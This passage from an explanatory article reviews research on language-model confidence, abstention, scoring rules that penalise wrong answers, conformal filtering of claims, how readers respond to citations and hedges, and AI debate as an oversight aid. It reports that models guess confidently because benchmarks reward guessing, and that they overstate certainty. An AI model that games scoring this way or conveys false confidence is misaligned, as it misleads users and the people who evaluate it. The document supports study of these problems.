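| Lowest rating answered | Answered | Wrong | Error rate | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 | Score, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
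| 0.95 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 36 | 32 | **20** |
| 0.8 | 70 | 8 | 11% | 54 | **38** | −10 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 16 | 18% | **58** | 26 | −70 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 24 | 24% | 52 | 4 | −140 |

Plotting the error rate against the share of questions answered gives a curve, and the best point on it depends on how harmful a mistake would be. The shape of the curve depends only on how well the ratings rank the answers.

Poor calibration puts the system at the wrong point on the curve without changing the curve itself. Suppose the same system is overconfident and rates the second group 0.92 instead of 0.8. A user with k = 9 sets the threshold at 0.9, as the rule requires, and the system answers 70 questions instead of 40. The score drops from 20 to −10, which is worse than declining everything.

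*Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) measured this effect with retrieved passages. Three models answered questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require facts from several passages, and stated their confidence in each answer. The system gave an answer if the confidence was at least 0.7. Otherwise it fetched more passages, up to three times, and then gave up. Chhikara applied this rule twice to the same stored answers, first with the raw confidence and then with the confidence corrected by isotonic regression.

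A threshold of 0.7 is right for k = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The last column applies that cost to Chhikara's results, per 100 questions:

| Model and questions | Answered, raw → corrected | Right among those answered | Score at k = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 99.6% → 88.5% | 70.9% → 89.0% | 3 → 56 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 99.9% → 95.0% | 60.9% → 79.9% | −30 → 31 |
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 100% → 55.7% | 42.1% → 83.1% | −93 → 24 |
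| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 91.4% → 36.0% | 49.9% → 80.3% | −61 → 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 95.4% → 65.3% | 43.7% → 59.5% | −84 → −23 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 99.7% → 7.3% | 15.9% → 45.5% | −180 → −6 |

The correction reduced the number of right answers on MuSiQue, so it would have looked like a failure if only right answers were counted. It helped in all six cases when wrong answers were penalized at the rate implied by a threshold of 0.7. Part of the gain on HotpotQA came from the system reading more passages when its confidence was lower.

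After the correction, answers rated 0.7 or higher should have been right at least 70 per cent of the time, but two models fell short of this on MuSiQue. Chhikara had fitted the correction to both question sets together, using answers given without passages. It still improved calibration after one or two rounds of passages, but after the third, the corrected ratings were less well calibrated than the raw ones for all three models.

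Instead of declining, a system can read more before answering. On HotpotQA, a system that always read all three portions and then answered every question would have scored 43 to 64 by the same measure, more than the corrected rule did with any of the models. This comparison ignores the effort of searching, and the portions always included the passages that contained the answer. On MuSiQue, where many answers were still wrong after all three portions, declining was the better policy.

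### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that models state falsehoods partly because developers train and test them with k = 0. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

The argument has a statistical part, which concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If the statements to be sorted are half valid and half random errors, then

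error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses, and δ measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at that cut-off. Both correction terms are usually small. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so V/E is about 0.005.

A model seldom misspells because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can't tell the right date from the wrong ones if it has never seen that birthday. Extending a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a lower bound on these errors. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The bound uses the share of facts seen only once because it estimates how often the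 next fact will be one the model has never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors. But δ concerns the probabilities of pieces of text, so the theorem doesn't imply that a system with calibrated trust ratings must make false claims. It also doesn't constrain a model after further training. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

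Kalai and colleagues also argue that models still don't decline enough because of how tests are scored. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, marks replies out of 10, and its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply but a 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors.

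Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, in figures from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

The model o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini when only right answers count, but GPT-5-mini is better if a wrong answer does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a right one does good. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8 per cent right, against 20.2 per cent for o4-mini. Only about 9 per cent of its extra guesses were right, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

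### Stating the cost of a mistake

The proposed remedy is to keep the existing tests but state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. The instructions might say that a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. The 2025 version mistakenly gives the penalty for 75 per cent as 2. Some examinations already do something similar, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

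Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models using SimpleQA. They also tested a simple check, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent:

| Model | Right, no rule stated: alone → with check | Score, k = 1 stated: alone → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
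| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's score on an ordinary leaderboard, so a developer who cares about rankings would leave it out, but it raises every score when the penalty applies. It helped even when the researchers applied the penalty without telling the models. Stating the penalty in the question also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22.

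The models did not adjust nearly enough. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Several objections remain. Users rarely state a penalty for errors, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so a test with undisclosed scoring is closer to ordinary use. A single penalty also counts all errors equally, although a mistake about a lift's maximum load is worse than one about an acronym. And scoring answers only as right, wrong or declined provides no category for a useful reply such as "probably 1986, but check".

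The statistical account also does not fully explain why language models invent references, one of their best-known errors. Books and papers are usually mentioned many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so few of them should count as facts seen once. Kalai and colleagues suggest a plausible but different explanation, that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database would.

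It is also hard to show how much of the guessing comes from the tests. The *Nature* experiment shows which scoring rules would reward a developer for adding a check, but it didn't involve training any models under the different rules. The training experiment by Damani and colleagues, described earlier, gives more direct evidence. Rewarding only right answers left a small model badly overconfident, and adding a Brier penalty largely corrected this on familiar questions.

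Better incentives can remove only the errors that a model makes with low confidence. If a model repeats a popular misconception with a confidence of 0.95, then under the rule it should still answer unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 19 times the reward for a right one.

### AA-Omniscience

Some evaluators already penalize wrong answers. The *Nature* article cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already built a test on the same principle in November 2025.

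Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A program wrote them from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer. Models answer from memory, without search. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, though not what a mistake costs. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of each,

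score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The score sets k at 1 and runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly. If a model gets 54 per cent of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, the rate applies only to the other 46 per cent. The model therefore answers about 40 per cent of all the questions wrongly, and its score is between 13 and 14.

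Only three of the 36 models tested at the launch scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although it got fewer questions right (36 per cent) than Grok 4 and GPT-5 (both 39 per cent). GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81 per cent of the questions it didn't get right.

Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though version 1.1, from October 2026, lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, at 68 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.

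The published figures are enough to work out how the first and third models differ:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% |

Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and Carbon is better if the penalty is higher. The official ranking is correct for k = 1, but it needs to be recalculated for any other penalty.

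### Removing claims until the rest are right

When a long answer contains doubtful claims, a system can delete them and keep the rest instead of declining to answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, show how to choose a cut-off for deleting claims so that, in a stated proportion of answers, all the remaining claims are correct.

The method needs n answers split into claims, with a score for each claim and a verdict on whether it is true. Let α be the permitted rate of failure:

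1. For each answer, find r, the highest score of any false claim in it. Deleting every claim that scores r or less leaves only true ones. (If the answer has no false claims, r is the lowest possible score.)
2. Sort the n values of r from lowest to highest.
3. Take the value in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the cut-off, q.
4. In new answers, keep only the claims that score above q.

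Suppose that nine marked answers have r values of 0, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and that at least 80 per cent of edited answers must be free of errors. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, q is the eighth-smallest value, 0.7. Suppose also that the claims in the earlier answer about the Marley museum score 0.95 for Kingston, 0.9 for being a museum, 0.75 for the anniversary and 0.6 for the year 1987. The system deletes the year and keeps three true claims. If "1987" had scored 0.8, it would have stayed in.

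A new answer has its own unknown r. If it comes from the same pool as the nine, its r is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten values are sorted. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth of the nine known values. In that case, every false claim in the new answer falls at or below the cut-off.

This step requires the old and new answers to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. The condition fails if users ask about more obscure people than those in the calibration set, or if the developer changes the model. A change in the passages can also break it, so a cut-off set on answers with Wikipedia passages carries no guarantee for answers drawn from gossip sites. Chhikara's correction is not a conformal method, but it shows how a fit made without passages can go wrong when passages are added.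 Geissler and colleagues' conformal filter for search results, described earlier, also backfired where the search often missed the right passage.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is an average over questions. As with calibrated ratings, good results on famous people can hide bad ones on obscure people, so a target of 80 per cent doesn't mean that each answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 answers into halves, setting the cut-off on one half and testing it on the other, the results had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

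Stricter targets need more marked answers: at least 19 for a target of 95 per cent, and at least 99 for 99 per cent. With only nine marked answers, a 95 per cent target would require the tenth value in a list of nine. No such value exists, so the only safe course is to delete everything.

The guarantee holds for any scores, including random ones, because an empty answer counts as free of errors. Good scores are what save the text. The best practical method that Mohri and Hashimoto tried scored each claim by how many of five further answers from GPT-4 repeated it. These are their approximate results for GPT-4, which is now an old model:

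| Questions | Gain in answers free of errors | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | from 25% to 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 15 points | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | 15 points | about a tenth |

A biography of Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and three supposed nominations for a literary award, but still mentioned his newspaper, books and teaching. A biography of Romanian activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore shrank to little more than his dates and where he came from. Specific details tend to disappear first, and they are often what the reader wanted.

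*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes this scoring as independent because each claim passes or fails by itself. This works better for a biography than for a mathematical argument, where deleting one step can leave the next without a basis.

### Do models use their confidence when they decline?

The thresholds discussed so far come from outside the model. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models also apply a threshold of their own. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded the probability each model gave to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, which was to decline to answer.

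GPT-4o got 63.7 per cent of questions right when it had no option to decline. When declining was added as a fifth option, it got 30.0 per cent right and 13.4 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. Its confidence without that option predicted which questions it would decline far better than their difficulty or subject did. It declined half the time at a confidence of about 0.77, and the chance of declining rose gradually, by about 12 percentage points for each drop of 0.1 in confidence.

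For every 100 questions, declining to answer lost GPT-4o about 34 right answers and prevented 23 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if k, the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one, is above about 1.5. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them had one. On separate questions, the model's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, so declining only when confidence fell below a strict cut-off would probably have lost fewer right answers.

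To test whether low confidence causes a model to decline questions, the researchers altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the hidden states for 25 high-confidence questions and for 25 low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model processed new questions. The model declined 28.2 per cent of questions when its hidden states were unaltered, 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

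That is strong evidence that something in the hidden state controls declining, but it is less certain that this is the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers chose the 50 questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the difference they added may include a tendency to pick the fifth option regardless of confidence. The same problem affects their estimate that 67 per cent of the effect passed through confidence, because their measure of confidence also included the probability of declining.

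In the last experiment, the instructions set a confidence threshold, from 0 to 100 per cent, below which the model should decline. GPT-4o declined more often at higher thresholds, but it followed them only loosely. When it was 80 per cent confident, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46 per cent, where it should always have answered. Changing the threshold barely affected Gemma until the researchers reworded the prompt. DeepSeek came closest to giving equal weight to its own confidence and the stated threshold.

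These are older models, but the results are relevant to the plan to write penalties into test questions. GPT-4o declined too often for the stated threshold, whereas the four newer models in the *Nature* experiment answered too often when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points. All five models responded to the instruction, but none can be trusted to apply the number in it. A developer who needs a particular error rate still has to set the cut-off outside the model, using marked answers.

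## Do trust ratings help people judge answers?

A system that declines a question has decided for its reader. If it answers, the reader has to decide whether to believe it.

Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that people's usual ways of making this decision mostly fail with chatbots. Magnus, a philosopher, considers five of them:

| What the reader considers | Why it helps with other sources | Why it fails with a chatbot |
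|---|---|---|
| Authority | Established sources have earned trust | A chatbot has a model of how people talk, not of the world they talk about |
| Style | People who write like physicists usually know some physics | A chatbot can write like an expert whether or not the content is right |
| Content | A plausible statement from a sincere person is often good enough | A chatbot doesn't separate guesses from assertions, so plausibility is no reason for belief |
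| A test on familiar matters | A source that is right about what the reader knows is probably right a little beyond it | A chatbot's reliability can run out anywhere |
| Agreement | Several sources seldom make the same mistake | Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one |

(Magnus calls the fourth method calibration, but he doesn't mean matching ratings to frequencies.) The third method still works, but only for rejecting obviously absurd claims.

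In Magnus's example, ChatGPT could describe inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, quite well, but it often gave terrible answers about a closely related idea, the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. One answer listed the three people as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, although the last two surnames should be Rudner and Douglas. Other answers got the surnames right and sounded plausible.

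That was ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, answering from memory. Magnus is probably too pessimistic about asking several chatbots, since Tan and colleagues found that different models often make different consistent errors. But a fluent answer still gives a reader no sign of which claims the model got wrong.

### Checking the text instead

A reader who has the supporting text can avoid most of these problems. If a chatbot answers "1986" and links to the Daily Gleaner's report, the reader can open the report and look for the year, so the chatbot's authority and style no longer matter. The reader still has to decide whether to believe the Gleaner, but the methods in the table work reasonably well for newspapers.

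Even strict checking of sources can pass a false claim. Dunn's *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models* describes a student project at the University of Chicago that tried to write a procedure for checking simple claims. The strictest version required several reputable sources from the model and another found by the checker. It still passed the claim "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" (paranormal knowledge of the future). Dunn found direct or indirect support for the claim in sources including a CBC news article, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and two books by academics. One likely reason is that believers in precognition use the word more than sceptics do, so a search mostly returns believers' work.

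Dunn was trying to make the procedure fail, and counted a source as supporting the claim whenever someone could reasonably read it that way. A good support checker might have flagged the word "conclusively", but it would not catch a falsehood that reputable sources plainly state.

### Do readers look at the citations?

Checking also takes effort, and few readers do it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot in March 2024. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were pages that Google returned when the researchers searched for the finished answer. For others, they were random links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

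Citations raised trust, but five citations raised it no more than one did. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones, though the researchers report that even random ones increased it. Participants can't have known where the links led on most answers, because they checked a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8 per cent). Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation's number to display a web address, so even fewer people may have read a page.

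The advantage disappeared when participants checked random citations. Their average trust was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. People who checked citations also trusted the answers less in general, but checking may not be the cause, because people who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it.

### What readers think a model knows

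A rating would save readers the trouble of checking if it told them which answers to doubt. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information readers already get from an ordinary answer. They recruited 301 people and gave each of them 40 questions, with a model's answer and usually its explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they took from its probabilities for the options or from P(True). These are the AUROCs when participants saw the model's normal explanations:

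| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they were also badly overconfident. Part of the overconfidence may come from the questions, which the researchers picked to cover a wide range of model confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, which may be less often than readers expected. But the choice of questions wouldn't explain why readers struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones.

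In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest responses gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Participants trusted longer explanations more but were no better at spotting errors in them. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest responses.

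Participants trusted answers most when they included "I am sure" and least when they included "I am not sure". The researchers therefore simulated a system that chooses its wording to match its confidence, by keeping only the estimates for answers where the two happened to match. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved, though their estimates were generally still less well calibrated than the model's confidence.

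Asking a model to sound unsure can introduce errors into its explanation. GPT-3.5 was asked about a moving cart that hits another and sticks to it, and correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it added that they might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Small differences in wording can greatly affect whether people use an answer. In a simulated trivia task from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on the answer 4 per cent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92 per cent after "I'm completely sure it's".

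Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in a more realistic setting. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. One group had no AI system. The other three saw answers from an invented AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. Half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" for one of these three groups, and with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but" for another. The third saw no hedges.

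Participants who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than those who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

The gain in accuracy is surprising because the researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Doubting answers at random wouldn't have helped either. The questions were yes-or-no, so rejecting a wrong answer gained a point and rejecting a right one lost a point, and these would have cancelled out because right and wrong answers were equally common. Participants must have become more willing to reject the wrong answers in particular, most likely because the hedges made them think harder or look elsewhere.

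More detailed warnings don't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with identical AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants saw no uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words:

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the AI | Other effects, compared with no scores |
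|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | No increase | Less confidence in their own answers |
| Each step | No increase | Less confidence in their own answers, and less checking of links and web searches |
| Each word | Increased | |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Participants who saw scores for each step seem to have relied on them instead of checking the answer themselves. Shading a few words may similarly have led participants to trust the unshaded ones. The study can't separate the effect of the level of detail from that of the kind of signal, because the word scores came from token probabilities, which partly reflect doubt about wording, while the other scores came from the model's stated confidence.

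### Judging wording by its effect

If the same hedge can affect people in unexpected ways, one solution is to judge a text by what its readers come to believe. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, do this. Their reader reads a model's text, then gives a probability to each possible answer to a related question. In the simplest version of their definition, the model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if

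P(reader's top answer is right | reader gives it probability β) = β

for every β. If a model's paragraphs leave someone 70 per cent sure of various dates, about 70 per cent of those dates should be right. The model may write "70 per cent", "probably" or anything else that has this effect. A model can therefore be calibrated for one reader and not for another who takes "probably" to mean something different.

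The training has two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same subject. A stronger model merges them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how many of the paragraphs make it. The first model then learns to write such merged paragraphs directly.
2. The model writes new paragraphs. A program standing in for the reader uses each one to answer a related question, and the model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that this reader gives to the right answer.

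Suppose a paragraph about the Marley museum leaves the reader with a probability of 0.7 for 1986, the right answer, and 0.3 for 1987. The reward is ln 0.7, or −0.36. A paragraph that states 1987 as fact and leaves only 0.05 for 1986 gets ln 0.05, or −3.00. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 brings no advantage here, because the reader learns nothing about the right answer.

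The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on trivia questions and compared it with a version trained only to give correct answers. Readers of the first model's answers made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of the second's, and were right at least as often. This was true of human readers on trivia and of simulated readers on scientific and biomedical questions. The first model's calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although it contained far less factual knowledge.

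The model also wrote better-calibrated biographies, though it had never been trained to write them. One was of Rory Byrne, the racing-car designer whom Llama 3.3 mistook for an architect. The model was 75 per cent confident that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland (he was born in South Africa). It was also 90 per cent confident that he had won design awards including the Loeb Award, which is for business journalism. A model can make mistakes like this and still be well calibrated, as long as only about one in ten of the claims it makes with 90 per cent confidence is wrong.

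In the question-answering tests, the researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew. The results therefore show that a text can convey a model's confidence to readers, but they don't show how people would combine it with their own knowledge.

### Do models' words match their confidence?

Most models don't have this training. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites earlier findings that they rarely hedge because they favour sounding helpful and decisive. When they do hedge, they might still use each phrase consistently. If so, a reader could learn what "perhaps" indicates in a particular model's answers.

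Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of the model's repeated answers that did not contradict the sentence. For each phrase, they averaged this confidence over the sentences that used it, then tested how well the average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same phrase.

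On new questions from the same set, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other sets it was between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who learned what "perhaps" means in GPT-5's trivia answers would often misread it on another subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence was nearly the same for every phrase, so readers could learn little from its choice of phrase.

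Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order on different question sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For such models, a reader can treat a hedge as a warning but can't rely much on the differences between hedges.

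*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that changes the hedges in an answer after it has been written. The program estimates how confident the answer sounds and corrects that number by Platt scaling. It then looks up hedges that convey the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58 per cent on questions like those used to fit the correction. Language models rated how confident the hedges sounded, so the method still needs testing on people.

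### Two models argue over a text

Hedges don't help a reader who needs to know what a long text says but has no time to read it. In a debate, two people or models argue for rival answers and quote the text, and a judge who hasn't read all of it chooses between them. Ideally, if the debater defending the wrong answer leaves out relevant passages, the opponent will quote them.

Early tests found that debate did not help people judge answers. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not make judges more accurate, though selected extracts from the passage did. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round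 of counter-arguments, and judges still did about equally well with or without the debate.

Akbir Khan and colleagues got much better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Language models debated the answers, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 60 per cent of the time with neither the text nor a debate. For judges that were language models, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

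The two sets of experiments differed in several ways. Khan's debaters were models selected for persuasiveness and argued for more rounds, and judges could see the text only through quotations. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the human judges more accurate, which suggests that right answers are easier to defend when both sides argue well. Verified quotations probably helped by giving judges text they could rely on, as the extracts had in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues.

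Later work in 2024 suggests that hearing both sides matters more than the exchange between them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with a single adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer, and with a pair of advisers who defended different answers without replying to each other:

| Judge hears | Easy questions | Hard questions |
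|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two separate advisers | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

A second adviser accounts for nearly all of the gain on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones. The judges, which were language models, were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates.

In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that debate also helped people judge disputed claims about COVID-19 more than a single AI adviser did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports favourable results when weak judges have to reward stronger models.

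Debate over a hidden text tests whether the text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. So if the text is the Jamaica Observer's article, the debater who argues for 1987 ought to win.

### When a rating changes a decision

A rating improves a reader's accuracy only if it corrects more mistakes than it causes. Let a be the share of answers on which the reader would have been right without the rating. Let c be the share of the reader's mistakes that the rating corrects, and s the share of right decisions that it spoils. Then

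change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × s

Suppose a warning leads readers to correct 20 per cent of their mistakes and to abandon 5 per cent of their right answers. If they would have been right half the time without it, their accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points. If they would have been right 90 per cent of the time, it falls by 2.5 points. Kim and colleagues found that hedges helped readers when a system was wrong on half the questions, but the same hedges could make readers less accurate when a system is usually right. Avoiding this requires good enough discrimination between right and wrong answers that the warnings appear mainly on the wrong ones.

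Readers who reject an answer also need a better one. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants for their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these matched the model's 82 per cent of the time. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Matching the explanations to the model's confidence helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate, because they didn't know enough to find the right one.

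Outside an experiment, a reader who doubts an answer can open the source, ask someone who knows or leave the question undecided. A low rating on an answer about a drug dose is useful if it leads a patient who would have taken the wrong dose to ask a pharmacist. It makes no difference to a patient who was going to ask anyway, and a high rating on a wrong dose could stop that patient from asking.
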